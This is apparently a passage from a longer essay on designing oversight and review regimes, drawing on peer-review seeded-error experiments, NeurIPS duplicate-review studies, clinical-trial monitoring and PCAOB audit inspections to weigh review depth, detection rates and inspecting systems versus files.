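Frequent rotation is inefficient for complex work. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning reviewers for longer than a year where they need time to learn about a client, as financial auditors do. A single term of about three years that the organisation can neither renew nor cut short would keep much of this knowledge without giving reviewers hope of repeat business. A lottery also needs a pool of qualified people, which may be small in specialised fields such as auditing AI research. If most of them hope to work for the organisations they review, assigning them at random won't make them independent, and they may need to be banned from taking such jobs for a few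 years.

Paying reviewers for accuracy is harder to copy. It worked in Gujarat because two people with the same equipment could measure the same chimney and compare readings. Reviewers judging a safety argument may honestly disagree, and paying them to match a re-checker would encourage them to guess what the re-checker will say. If there are only ten reviews a year, re-checking one in five gives two comparisons, which is too few to rank the reviewers by accuracy. A designer facing these problems can pay a flat fee and use re-checks to look for clear failures, such as a test the reviewer reported but never ran.

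## Deciding how deep each review goes: evidence from peer review and research audits

Even an honest, independent reviewer misses faults when they have too little time to look for them. Most organisations have a fixed number of reviewer hours, so giving each item more time means reviewing fewer items.

Suppose a journal has 100 papers and 100 hours of reviewers' time. Twenty papers contain a visible fault, such as a reference to a nonexistent article, and ten contain a hidden one, such as invented data. A one-hour review catches 80% of visible faults and 2% of hidden ones. A ten-hour review, in which the reviewer also examines the data, catches 90% of visible faults and 50% of hidden ones.

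| Plan | Papers reviewed | Visible faults found | Hidden faults found |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour each | 100 | 16 | 0.2 |
| Ten hours each | 10 | 1.8 | 0.5 |

In general, if there are *H* hours in total and each review takes *t* hours, reviewers can open *H*/*t* items. If *p* is again the share of faulty items and *s*(*t*) is the sensitivity of a review that lasts *t* hours, then:

faults found = (*H*/*t*) × *p* × *s*(*t*)

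Spending ten times as long on each item is worthwhile only if it raises sensitivity more than tenfold, which is impossible for any fault that quick reviews catch more than 10% of the time. The same comparison applies to deterrence, because the chance of catching a given fault, *r* × *s*, changes in the same proportion.

In the example, the ten-hour plan finds 0.3 more hidden faults and 14.2 fewer visible ones, so it is the better plan only if a hidden fault does more than about 47 times as much harm as a visible one. Invented data in a drug trial might well be that much worse than a false reference, but most hidden faults are not.

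Visible faults can be very common. *A Vision for the Future of an AI-Integrated Research Ecosystem* (2026) cites an analysis of 111 million references in 2.5 million papers that found about 147,000 citations from 2025 alone that language models had apparently made up. Checking whether a cited article exists takes little skill, so a journal can check every reference and leave its reviewers' time for harder questions.

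### How many planted errors reviewers catch

The sensitivities in the example are invented. Researchers measure real ones by planting faults, called seeded errors, and counting how many the reviewers catch.

For *Who Reviews the Reviewers?* (1998), Baxt, Waeckerle and colleagues wrote a fictitious report of a migraine drug trial, put 10 major and 13 minor errors in it, and sent it to the reviewers of an emergency-medicine journal. Reviewers who recommended rejecting the paper found 39% of the major errors, those who asked for revisions found 30%, and the 15 who wanted to accept it found 17%. About two-thirds of all reviewers did not notice that the results failed to support the conclusions.

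Godlee and colleagues (1998) added eight weaknesses to a paper already accepted by a medical journal, then sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 reports they got back mentioned two of the weaknesses on average. Neither hiding the authors' names from reviewers nor making reviewers sign their reports significantly changed how many weaknesses they mentioned.

The largest of these experiments took place at the *BMJ*, a general medical journal. For *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (2004), Schroter, Black and colleagues took three published trial reports, removed the authors' names, changed the titles, and planted nine major and five minor errors in each. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (2008), their later analysis of the same experiment, reports that reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third.

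| Experiment | Reviews | Major errors or weaknesses planted | Average share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baxt and colleagues | 203 | 10 | about 34% |
| Godlee and colleagues | 221 | 8 | about 25% |
| Schroter and colleagues, first paper | 607 reviewers took part | 9 | 29% |

Most of the *BMJ* reviewers still correctly rejected these very poor papers. A reviewer with a 30% chance of noticing each fault, independently of the others, has a 96% chance of noticing at least one of nine. If the paper has only one serious fault, the chance is 30%. A reviewer who reliably rejects terrible papers may therefore often miss a single fatal mistake in an otherwise good paper.

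Three such reviewers would together catch 66% of single faults if they missed faults independently, but reviewers tend to notice the same things. In all three *BMJ* papers, the error they reported most often was biased randomisation, meaning a flawed method of assigning patients to treatments. Over 60% of reviewers who rejected a paper had spotted it, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not reject. Reviewers often missed errors about the study's context.

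Reviewers may normally catch more or fewer errors than these experiments suggest. Schroter and colleagues told reviewers that the papers were part of a study and did not pay them, which may have led some to try less hard and others harder. Some reviewers may have stopped once they had found enough errors to condemn a paper. Others looked up the original articles, realised that someone had altered the versions they were reviewing and searched harder. In the experiment by Godlee and colleagues, reviewers who were unaware of the study did not perform significantly differently from the rest, so knowing about a study may not matter much.

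Reviewers look harder for errors when they dislike the result. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) summarises an experiment in which 210 reviewers for two orthopaedic journals read one of two versions of a trial report, which differed only in whether the treatment had worked. Reviewers found more errors in the version that reported no difference and gave its methods lower marks, although the methods were identical in both.

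### Better reviewers, training and checklists

Schroter and colleagues randomly assigned reviewers to a full day of training, a self-taught package or no training, and sent them the second paper two to three months later. On average, the self-taught group found 3.14 of the paper's nine major errors, the group that attended the training day found 2.96, and the untrained group found 2.13. Training did not change how long the reviews took. About six months after the training, the trained groups still found slightly more errors than the untrained group, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for reviewers' performance on the first paper.

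In the best case, training raised the share of errors that reviewers caught from 24% to 35%, so they still missed about six of the nine. The reviewers had expected more, with around four in five thinking their reviews would improve. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, pooled ten studies of training and concluded that it may slightly improve error detection.

Choosing better reviewers may help more. Callaham and colleagues asked journal editors to rate reviewers and then compared the ratings with the reviewers' performance on a fictitious manuscript. Highly rated reviewers reported twice as many flaws as poorly rated ones. Reviewers' rates of recommending acceptance poorly predicted how many flaws they found, so an editor can't identify those who find more flaws by picking the ones who reject the most papers.

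Reviewers also need to know what to look for. According to Cochrane, emails reminding them to check items on a reporting checklist probably make little or no difference. Making them work through the items seems to do more. In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, junior researchers used an online tool that took them through a checklist for reporting clinical trials. They judged the reporting in 119 manuscripts more accurately than the journals' usual reviewers had. However, this kind of checklist checks whether reporting is complete, and would not expose invented data.

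### When two committees review the same paper

Editors don't know how many faults a real paper contains, so researchers often measure whether two groups of reviewers make the same decision about it.

NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, has twice had two separate committees review the same papers. In 2014, its programme chairs did this for about 10% of submissions. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, report that the committees made different decisions on 43 of 166 papers, or 26%. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other accepted about half.

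*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes the larger repeat in 2021. The two committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23%. If both had accepted papers at random at the same rate as the real committees, they would have disagreed on 35%. Again, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

Reviewers can disagree because they value different things, without either having missed anything, so it does not follow that half of the decisions were mistakes. Cortes and Lawrence estimate that about half of the variation in reviewers' scores, after adjusting for how generous each reviewer was, came from opinions that other reviewers did not share. In 2021, Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the senior reviewers responsible for papers with split decisions what had happened. In 48% of responses, they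 said the paper was borderline and could have gone either way.

Two reviewers can also agree and both be wrong. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees would agree perfectly if both accepted the papers with the most references. Agreement also wouldn't reveal a fault that neither committee could see. If 5% of papers contain invented data and no reviewer opens the data, the committees can agree on all of those papers without detecting any fabrication.

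Some of the disagreement does come from missed faults. In 2021, one committee sometimes found an incorrect proof, a flaw in the method or very similar earlier work that the other had overlooked. The conference normally accepted a paper if either committee recommended it, but it rejected four such papers for what it considered a fatal flaw.

Annual submissions to NeurIPS grew more than fivefold between the two experiments, yet Beygelzimer and her co-authors found no sign that decisions had become more arbitrary. Overloaded reviewers could still have missed more faults, because two committees that both miss more don't necessarily disagree more. Cortes and Lawrence found that late reviews in 2014 were shorter, gave higher scores and came from less confident reviewers, which may reflect time pressure.

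### What each reviewer notices

The reviews from the 2021 experiment are also public. *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to split 2,319 of them into separate comments and match those that made the same point. The reviews covered 298 accepted papers, each with six to eleven reviewers across the two committees.

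On average, a paper's reviewers raised 27 distinct issues between them, and 81% of these issues were each mentioned by only one reviewer. A single reviewer covered about 20% of the 27, and a committee of three or four covered 57%. Liu and his co-authors estimate from the overlap between reviewers that adding more similar reviewers would eventually have raised the total to about 90 issues for a typical paper. By that estimate, one reviewer raises about 6% of the issues that such reviewers would eventually find.

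The 6% isn't comparable to the 25% to 35% of planted errors that reviewers catch. Many of the issues are matters of opinion or minor requests, and all of these papers were good enough for the conference to accept. The language model may also have failed to match some comments that made the same point, which would lower the estimate.

Reviewers were also often wrong. Liu and his co-authors used the language model to search 101 of the papers for evidence against each criticism. Of the criticisms it could check this way, it classified 18% as clearly contradicted by the paper. Some of these may have been right at the time, because Liu and his co-authors had only the final papers, and authors could have added the missing material after the review. In a test on 50 criticisms with known answers, the model classified 48 correctly.

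The paper contradicted criticisms raised by both committees about as often as those raised by only one. An editor who acts only on shared criticisms would therefore discard most of what reviewers notice without gaining accuracy, at least by this measure.

### Adding software to the review

Liu and his co-authors built checklists from old reviews. They used software to group past criticisms into broader and broader items, then chose the level of detail at which agreement between reviewers of the same paper most exceeded agreement between reviewers of different papers. This gave a list of about 100 items for each of the two conferences they studied. A language model checks a paper against the list and shows the results to the reviewers.

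Tests of the checklist mainly used language models to simulate reviewers. For a committee of three, the checklist reduced the error in a paper's average score by 58% for papers from NeurIPS and 21% for papers from ICLR, another machine-learning conference. When 20 human participants ranked papers, it reduced the error, measured against the NeurIPS ranking, from 0.48 to 0.22.

In the simulation, "error" meant distance from the score that a large group of similar reviewers would give without the checklist. The reduction shows that three reviewers came closer to the whole group's opinion, which could still be wrong. Liu and his co-authors also warn that a shared list can draw every reviewer's attention away from faults it omits. A small test measured detection more directly, by having a language model look for 32 points that human reviewers had raised. The model found about 94% of them with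 the 100-item list, but broad items are easier to match, and it found only 34% with a list of 2,000 narrower items.

*APRES* (2026) reports that committees of language models disagreed less often than the human NeurIPS committees, especially when the models came from the same company's model family. Models with similar training could easily make the same mistakes, so I would not treat their agreement as evidence of accuracy. Human reviewers may now make those mistakes too if they use models to write their reviews. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) cites a post by the company Pangram, which estimated that 21% of ICLR reviews were AI-generated. Two reviewers who paste the same paper into the same model provide little more information than one reviewer would.

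Conferences are already trying out machine reviews at full scale. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes one such trial at a meeting of the AAAI, an association for AI research. To judge such a system, an editor would need to know how many planted or independently confirmed errors it catches and how much time people spend on its false alarms. Checking for contradictions within a paper seems a good first use. The NHS's *Effect of revealing authors conflicts of interests in peer review* mentions a study in which 260 readers missed 95% of 39 discrepancies in a clinical trial report. Finding them required only the report itself, and software can compare every number in a report with every other.

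### Giving reviewers the data

Reviewers can't find some faults from the manuscript alone, however long they study it. John Carlisle, an anaesthetist who edits for the journal *Anaesthesia*, examined 526 clinical trials submitted to it between 2017 and 2020. He had individual patient data, a spreadsheet with a row for each patient, for 153 of them and only the manuscript for the other 373. *False Individual Patient Data and Zombie Randomised Controlled Trials* (2021) reports that he found false data in 44% of the trials with spreadsheets and 2% of those without. Typical signs were values repeated in the same order for supposedly different patients.

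Suspicion was one reason the journal asked authors for their data, so the trials with spreadsheets were probably worse than the others. But if false data were only a quarter as common in the 373 trials without spreadsheets, at 11%, about 41 of those trials would have had false data. Carlisle found six, which would be 15% of them. He also made the judgments himself, so another assessor might have classified some trials differently.

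Reviewers sometimes need only one extra document to catch a problem. Barnett and colleagues, whose simulated laboratory audits are discussed under deterrence, cite a project that compared 67 trials in leading medical journals with their protocols, the plans that researchers write before a trial begins. In 58 of them, the published outcomes differed from the planned ones. Switching outcomes can let researchers present a chance result as the one they were looking for. A referee cannot detect the switch from the article alone, but can compare the two lists of outcomes fairly quickly if the protocol is also available.

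Fišar, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Reproducibility in Management Science*, had more than 700 reviewers try to reproduce the results of nearly 500 articles from one journal, which began requiring authors to provide their data and code in 2019. Among articles published under that rule, reviewers could fully or largely reproduce over 95% of those for which they had the data and the necessary equipment. They lacked some of the data for 29% of articles, and counting these as failures lowers the share to 68%. Before the rule, only 12% of articles came with materials, and reviewers could reproduce 55% of those.

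The rule probably led authors to tidy up their files because they knew someone might run them. A successful run shows that the code produces the published numbers from the data provided, but the data could still be fabricated or the analysis unsound, so a reproducibility check can't replace the kind of search Carlisle made.

### Partial and full checking in clinical trials

Clinical trials provide direct tests of whether checking everything is worthwhile. Sponsors often pay monitors to visit hospitals and compare trial records with patients' hospital notes, a practice called source-data verification. *Evaluating Source Data Verification as a Quality Control Measure in Clinical Trials* (Sheetz and colleagues, 2014) examined 1,168 trials. Staff changed 3.7% of the data after first entering it, but source-data verification led to changes in only 1.1% of the data. Automatic checks and other reviews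 prompted many of the remaining corrections.

Verification can be worthwhile even if it leads to few corrections, provided the corrected items matter. The German ADAMON study addressed this by comparing the condition of trials after different amounts of monitoring. In *Risk-Adapted Monitoring Is Not Inferior to Extensive On-Site Monitoring*, Brosteanu and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned 213 hospital sites in 11 academic trials to either extensive visits or a lighter scheme that set the number of visits and the checks according to each trial's risks. Independent auditors later examined patients' records at the sites for major breaches of good practice, such as problems with consent or eligibility.

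A similar share of patients in both groups had at least one major breach, although the lighter scheme used less than half as much monitoring. Major breaches were common even at the extensively monitored sites. Much of the extra effort apparently went into comparing figures, which did little to prevent the breaches the auditors were looking for.

OPTIMON, a French study with a similar design, was less conclusive because its researchers could not show that lighter monitoring met their preset standard for being no worse. Together, the two studies make a reasonable case for dropping some routine verification. They don't support dropping visits altogether, because the lighter schemes still directed checks to whatever seemed most likely to harm patients or spoil the results.

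*A Successful System of Scientific Data Audits for Clinical Trials* (Weiss and colleagues, 1993) describes audits in the Cancer and Leukemia Group B, an American network of hospitals that ran cancer trials together. Teams from other hospitals in the network visited each site at least once every three years and compared a sample of trial records with the patients' medical notes. Over roughly a decade, the teams found very few cases of fabrication.

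Fabrication may have been rare, the audits may have deterred it, or the auditors may have missed it. This kind of audit is good at exposing a trial record that contradicts the hospital notes, but much weaker at catching a doctor who falsifies the notes as well, because the two records will then match. The network had no comparable group of hospitals without audits, so the results can't show how much fabrication the audits prevented.

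### Why reviewers miss rare faults

Reviewers who seldom find problems may get worse at finding them. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. When tools were rare, volunteers got used to answering "no" and gave up searching sooner.

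Experts also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 50 breast X-rays with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of a hospital's screening service over nine months. Radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When six radiologists later read just those 100 cases, half of which had cancer, they missed 12%.

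Reading a paper or an audit file differs from searching an image, so the effect may not be the same size. Its cause plausibly carries over, since a reviewer who has passed 50 clean files in a row has little reason to expect a fault in the next. If so, a review regime that deters faults will gradually make its reviewers worse at spotting them. A clean run is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the reviewers may have become more likely to miss faults during the run.

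The effect also matters for interpreting seeded-error experiments. A manuscript with nine major errors has far more to find than an ordinary one, and a reviewer who has found two or three expects more. Reviewers could therefore catch a single fault in an otherwise sound paper less than 30% of the time. But a reviewer who stops after finding enough errors to reject a paper will miss others that they would have noticed in a better one. None of the three peer-review experiments can separate these effects.

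An organisation can counter the effect by planting faults regularly, so that reviewers find something often enough to keep looking. Airport security does this by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. The radiology study planted cases slowly to avoid changing how the radiologists worked, but an organisation that wants alert reviewers can plant them more often.

### Measuring what reviewers miss

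Planting faults also measures sensitivity. If reviewers catch 12 of 20 seeded errors, the estimate is 60%, with a 95% interval from about 36% to 81%. Narrowing the margin to plus or minus 10 percentage points would take almost 100 seeds. The seeds should resemble the faults the organisation fears most, because catching a planted arithmetic mistake doesn't show whether reviewers would notice a misleading experiment. Reviewers should know that seeds exist but not where they are, and someone has to keep a list so that no planted fault ends up in the finished work.

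Duplicate review can estimate how many faults reviewers miss without planting any. Suppose two reviewers independently examine the same files. One finds 12 faults and the other finds ten, with six faults on both lists. The first reviewer caught six of the second's ten, so the first's sensitivity is about 60%. The second caught six of the first's 12, so the second's is about 50%. The estimated number of faults is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. The reviewers found 16 of these between them, so about four remain. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals, and Liu and his co-authors used a version of it to estimate how many issues in a paper went unseen.

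The method can also be applied to the ethics checks at NeurIPS in 2021. Beygelzimer and colleagues report that one set of committees flagged 23 of the duplicated papers for ethics review and the other flagged 22, with only three papers on both lists. Taken literally, these figures imply that about 170 papers deserved a flag and that each set of committees caught only 13% or 14% of them. But three shared papers are too few for a firm estimate, and reviewers were unsure which papers they were supposed to flag. If many of the flags were mistaken and the two sets of committees seldom made the same mistakes, the number of papers that deserved a flag would be far lower.

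Capture-recapture errs in the other direction when both reviewers notice the easy faults and miss the hard ones. Their lists then overlap a great deal, and the method overestimates their sensitivity. It also cannot count faults that neither reviewer could have found. Duplicate reviews increased the committees' workload by about 10% in the NeurIPS experiment. *The Review Lottery* (2026) simulates a second committee from ordinary review records to avoid this extra work. With three reviewers per paper, its simulated rate of disagreement was close to the 23% observed at NeurIPS in 2021. Simulation may be an easy way to track agreement, but it doesn't measure sensitivity.

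The best check on blind spots that reviewers share is to re-examine some of the items they cleared, using a deeper method. Suppose reviewers find faults in eight of 100 items and clear the other 92. A second team spends ten times as long on 23 of the cleared items, chosen at random, and finds two faults. That projects to eight faults among the 92, so the first reviewers caught about half of an estimated 16. This estimate is rough, and the number missed could be anywhere from two to about 23. But the organisation can learn from even a single serious miss what kind of fault its normal reviews overlook, provided that the second team has data or methods that the first team lacked.

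### Dividing the hours

An organisation with rough estimates of sensitivity can do better than choose between the two plans at the start of this section. Suppose the journal with 100 papers and 100 reviewer hours uses software to screen every paper for visible faults. The software catches 70% of them. Reviewers spend ten hours weeding out its false alarms and the other 90 on nine deep reviews of randomly chosen papers. On average, the journal finds between 14 and 15 of the 20 visible faults and 0.45 of the ten hidden ones. This nearly matches the one-hour plan on visible faults and the ten-hour plan on hidden ones.

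Hidden faults still have only a 4.5% chance of discovery, so a penalty would have to be about 21 times the gain to deter someone from inventing data. Better access to data and code can raise that chance without adding review hours. If authors have to submit both in a standard form, and this cuts a deep review from ten hours to three, the journal can do 30 deep reviews in the same total time. The chance of discovery then rises to 15%, and a penalty of about six times the gain is enough.

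## Reviewing the work or the system behind it: evidence from financial audit

Longer reviews and better data help only with the files that reviewers open. An outside reviewer can instead examine the quality-control system, which shapes every file. In an audit firm, this system includes the rules for accepting clients, staffing audits and setting partners' pay. It also includes a second partner's review of each audit before the firm signs its opinion, and the firm's own inspections of finished work.

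Reviewing only a firm's audit files or only its system can mislead. A firm with a poor system still produces sound files when a careful partner makes up for bad training or a client's accounts are simple, and a reviewer who opens only those files will overrate the firm. A reviewer who reads only the manual will also overrate a firm whose staff don't follow it.

The PCAOB's *Analysis of Satisfactory and Unsatisfactory Remediation Determinations*, a staff paper on how 34 audit firms tried to repair their systems, gives several examples of the second problem. One firm set planning deadlines and missed them on most of its audits. Another added extra reviews before sign-off but could not show that anyone had acted on the reviewers' comments. Only two of seven partners attended a course meant for all of them. Some firms asserted that their staff took due care but offered no records to support this.

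How much inspectors can learn about a firm's system from its audit files depends on how many files they open. Suppose a good system produces serious faults in 5% of audits and a poor one in 20%, and that inspectors miss nothing. If they open five random files, all five will be clean 77% of the time under the good system and 33% of the time under the poor one, so a clean result is only weak evidence that the firm has the good system. If they open 64, they will find about three faulty audits on average under the good system and 13 under the poor one, and will seldom confuse the two. Examining the system directly therefore adds most at firms where inspectors can open only a handful of files. It also lets inspectors find a bad template before it causes faults in any audits.

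### A PCAOB inspection, step by step

A PCAOB inspection reviews both the work and the system behind it. Under the PCAOB's 2026 procedures, inspectors first choose the audits, usually the firm's most recent, and then the areas to examine within each one. They favour complex areas, those that matter most to the accounts, and those where auditors keep making mistakes.

If the working papers and interviews suggest a deficiency, inspectors discuss it with the firm and may ask for more documents. If they still suspect one, they send a comment form, a written description of the problem, and the firm can reply in writing. The PCAOB then decides whether the matter belongs in the report, which has four main parts:

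| Part | Contents | Public? |
|---|---|---|
| I.A | Audits in which the firm lacked enough evidence for its opinion when it signed | Yes |
| I.B | Other breaches of the PCAOB's standards or rules | Yes |
| I.C | Apparent breaches of the independence rules, including some that the firm found itself | Yes |
| II | Criticisms of the quality-control system | Only if the firm does not satisfy the Board within 12 months |

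The firm also sees a draft of the report and can contest the findings in private. It has 30 days to challenge them before the Board and, after the final report, another 30 days to ask the SEC for a review, as George Kramer, a former PCAOB lawyer, explains on the CLS Blue Sky Blog.

To assess the quality-control system, inspectors interview the firm's leaders and look at whether pay and promotion reward good auditing or just winning clients. They may check how the firm decides which clients to take on and how it supervises affiliates abroad. They also consider whether the faults in individual files have a common cause. They may compare their own view of an audit with that of the firm's internal inspectors. This comparison is optional under the procedures, but it is the most direct test of whether a firm can find its own errors.

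It takes a long time to find out whether an audit firm has fixed a weakness in its system. In an example from PCAOB staff, inspectors examine audits of 2024 accounts between April and August 2025 and the report is dated March 2026, so the firm has until March 2027 to fix its system. The staff would aim to decide by the end of July 2027 whether the firm has succeeded. In the past, the decision has come anywhere from four months to three years after the firm's deadline. Investors would therefore wait at least two and a half years from the end of the accounting year to learn of a weakness that the firm had failed to fix.

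Few criticisms become public, but some do. On 1 September 2026, the PCAOB published previously private parts of two reports because problems remained after 12 months (PCAOB, 2026). According to *Looking to the Future*, an older PCAOB speech, audit teams want to avoid findings in their own files, while firms want to keep criticism of their systems private. A regulator that moves its effort from files to systems weakens the audit teams' incentive unless they still expect someone to check their files.

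### What a deficiency shows

The PCAOB does not treat a Part I.A deficiency as proof of misconduct. The deficiency means that the auditor gave an opinion without enough evidence to support it, which is a failure in the audit even if the accounts are right.

The Center for Audit Quality (CAQ), which represents American audit firms, uses this distinction to play down the findings. CAQ's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) notes that only one of the 312 audits reviewed in 2025 led a company to restate its accounts. That comparison is too flattering because most of those audits had no serious deficiency. The 312 appear to be the audits inspected at the six largest firms, whose published deficiency rates imply about 40 deficient audits. At most one of those 40 or so led to a restatement.

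That is still low, which could mean that most deficiencies are harmless or that nobody found the errors behind them. Inspectors can't search a company's books for a misstatement, and the audit firm that goes back to do the missing work has an interest in finding that its original opinion was right.

A more serious objection is that inspectors punish poor record-keeping. They work mainly from the auditor's papers, so if a team runs a test but records it badly, it can look as if the test was never run. CFO Brew's *PCAOB Chair Jim Logothetis addresses the board's credibility problem* reports a call for inspectors to better distinguish genuine errors from "paperwork issues". Firms can use the discussions and comment forms to clear up such misunderstandings, but not to recreate a missing record.

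Aobdia (2019), in *Do practitioner assessments agree with academic proxies for audit quality?*, tested whether inspection findings are related to audit quality. He used confidential data to compare PCAOB findings and the results of firms' internal inspections with 15 measures that academics use to judge audits from the outside. Three of the measures were related to both kinds of inspection result: whether the company later restated its accounts, whether it only just avoided reporting a loss, and how much it paid for the audit. The link with restatements suggests that, on average, findings reflect more than untidy files, though some individual findings may still be mostly about paperwork.

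Because inspectors pick most files for their risk, the deficiency rate does not measure a firm's average quality, and it changes with the mix of files. Suppose 30% of risky audits and 10% of randomly chosen ones are deficient. If inspectors cut the share of risky audits in their sample from three-quarters to a half, the reported rate drops from 25% to 20% even though the auditors' work is the same.

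### What changed after inspections

Auditors of larger American companies must give an opinion on each company's internal controls as well as its accounts. An adverse opinion on the controls warns investors of a serious weakness in them. In *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, DeFond and Lennox (2017) compared audit firms over time and found that when inspectors reported more deficiencies in a firm's control audits, the firm went on to issue more of these adverse opinions.

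The increase in warnings included clients whose accounts were misstated at the time, so at least some of the added warnings were deserved, even if nervous auditors issued others to protect themselves. Audit fees also rose, which suggests that the firms did more work and that clients paid for it.

In *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, Lamoreaux (2016) studied foreign companies listed in the United States. The PCAOB is supposed to inspect their auditors, but some governments refused to let its inspectors in. Auditors the PCAOB could inspect gave more warnings that a client might not survive and reported more serious control weaknesses. Their clients' accounts also showed fewer signs of earnings manipulation. Lamoreaux found no such differences before the inspection regime began.

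Countries that admit American inspectors may have tightened their own rules in the same years, so the comparison isn't perfect. It also compares some chance of inspection with none, which is a bigger difference than most budget cuts would make. Still, it is good evidence that auditors respond to the prospect of inspection.

Neither study can separate the benefit of reviewing files from that of reviewing systems, because a PCAOB inspection includes both. The effect DeFond and Lennox found is linked to deficiencies in particular audits, so it would be risky to assume that it would survive without file reviews.

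### The fall to 8%

For all the firms it inspected, the PCAOB reported serious deficiencies in 46% of audits in 2023 and 39% in 2024. The Big Four did much better, and their results have moved a long way in both directions. Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* gives their combined rate for earlier years:

| Inspection year | Big Four audits with serious deficiencies |
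|---|---|
| 2020 | 12% |
| 2021 | 16% |
| 2022 | 26% |
| 2023 | 26% |
| 2024 | 20% |
| 2025 | 8% |

Thomson Reuters puts the 2025 rates at 5% for Deloitte and EY, 9% for PwC and 13% for KPMG. The next two firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, had rates of 34% and 33%. EY improved the most, from 37% in 2023 to 28% in 2024 and 5% in 2025.

Chance is a poor explanation for the fall. On the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Kramer puts the probability of a fall like EY's at 1 in 6,000 if nothing had changed, and of the combined fall at 1 in 14,000. These calculations assume the audits were selected at random, which most were not, but the fall is too large for that to matter much. The calculations don't show what changed.

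Audits may have improved. EY says it standardised its audits, dropped unnecessary steps and concentrated on the main risks. Kramer doubts that four firms could improve so much in a year. He writes that the rate would have been 17% if it had followed the trend from 2022, or 14% if it had followed the trend from 2023. But 8% looks less strange over a longer period, since the rate was 12% as recently as 2020.

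Kramer, who admits that his account is speculative, suspects that the Board, or possibly the SEC, removed findings that the staff had proposed. The reports on the Big Four's 2024 inspections all carried the same date, but this time Deloitte's and KPMG's were dated 21 May, PwC's 12 June and EY's 22 July, which might mean that some firms had challenged their drafts. He also notes that the PCAOB's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, and the SEC's chief accountant both used to work at EY, and he wants confirmation that they took no part in any EY challenge.

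The timing suggests that this doesn't explain most of the fall. Thomson Reuters reported the improvement from preliminary data while George Botic was still acting chairman, before Logothetis took office in February 2026. In December 2025, EY was already reported to be heading for a rate of 9% or less, which is at most about six deficient audits out of the 64 inspected. The final report had three. If the December figure was right, the drop from 28% to 9% came before any late changes to the report, which could have removed up to about three deficient audits.

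Inspectors might instead have gone easier on firms during the inspections. If audits had stayed the same, inspectors would have had to miss or drop 60% of the deficiencies they had reported a year earlier. They were clearly still willing to report problems at BDO and Grant Thornton, but Kramer is concerned about the largest firms.

A change in how inspectors select audits could also lower the deficiency rate. Inspectors chose three-quarters of their Deloitte sample for risk in both 2023 and 2025, yet the share of audits found deficient fell from 21% to 5%. The proportion chosen for risk therefore explains none of the fall, though inspectors may have changed which risks they looked for or which parts of the audits they read.

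Better auditing probably accounts for a good part of the improvement. The PCAOB could find out how much by giving a mix of 2023 and 2025 files to inspectors who had not seen them before, with the dates and earlier findings removed as far as possible. If they found as many faults in the 2025 files as in the 2023 ones, that would mean the original inspections had become more lenient.

### The plan to inspect quality control first

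PCAOB Chairman Logothetis wants to make the quality-control system the main subject of inspections. In a June 2026 speech, *PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Delivers Remarks at USC SEC Financial Reporting Conference*, he argues that inspectors now infer too much about a firm from a "non-statistical sample" of its audits and test the system itself too little. He has promised to keep a baseline of file reviews, and he would use further files to check how the system works in practice. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026) reports him saying that inspectors should use firms' internal assessments to find risky clients, and that they might inspect more audits as a result.

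He supports his case with past scandals. At Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, local offices had grown so independent that head office could not enforce its standards. At Marcum, a smaller firm, regulators alleged that the business had grown faster than its ability to supervise audits. Reviewing a few files at either firm might have revealed bad audits but not why there were so many.

His example of Adelphia, a company whose accounts led to charges in the early 2000s, gives his argument less support. The audit firm's system had flagged Adelphia as a risky client and assigned a special reviewer, but according to the SEC's allegations, that reviewer had little effect on the outcome. An inspector who checked only whether the firm identified risky clients and gave them extra review could have passed the system, because the failure occurred in the audit itself.

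The PCAOB (2026) set up a council of outside experts in May to advise on the new inspections, and in August it posted the slides that staff had prepared for them. The Board has not approved the ideas in them. PCAOB staff suggest setting the number of random file reviews by the firm's risk:

| Type of firm | Lower risk | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|
| Inspected every year | 10–25 files | 25–60 files |
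| Inspected every three years | 1–5 files | 1–10 files |

Inspectors would add files chosen for risk and others chosen to test particular controls. If the staff intend all the files in the table to be chosen at random, a large firm could face more random reviews than it does now. Deloitte, for example, had 12 in 2025. That increase would give a more representative picture of ordinary audits even if the total number of reviews fell.

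Inspectors could also rely on some of the firm's own tests at lower-risk firms, repeating a few to check them, but would do all the testing themselves at higher-risk firms.

The weakness is that the suggested signs of lower risk include a firm's evaluation of its own system and the results of its internal inspections. A firm whose internal inspectors miss most faults will report good results and get fewer outside checks. If 5% of its audits are faulty, ten random reviews have a 40% chance of finding at least one faulty audit, compared with 95% for 60 reviews. The staff would also consider outside evidence, such as restatements and past PCAOB findings, which limits the problem. Giving that evidence more weight than the firm's own results would limit it further.

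The staff also suggest new grades for findings. At present, an audit goes into Part I.A if the firm lacked enough evidence for its opinion. Under the new scale, inspectors would call it an "audit failure" only if the firm also needed to do more work to support the opinion, or might not be independent of the client. Some Part I.A findings would move down to "improvement required". Reports would also include other significant findings that they now omit, and would drop less significant ones.

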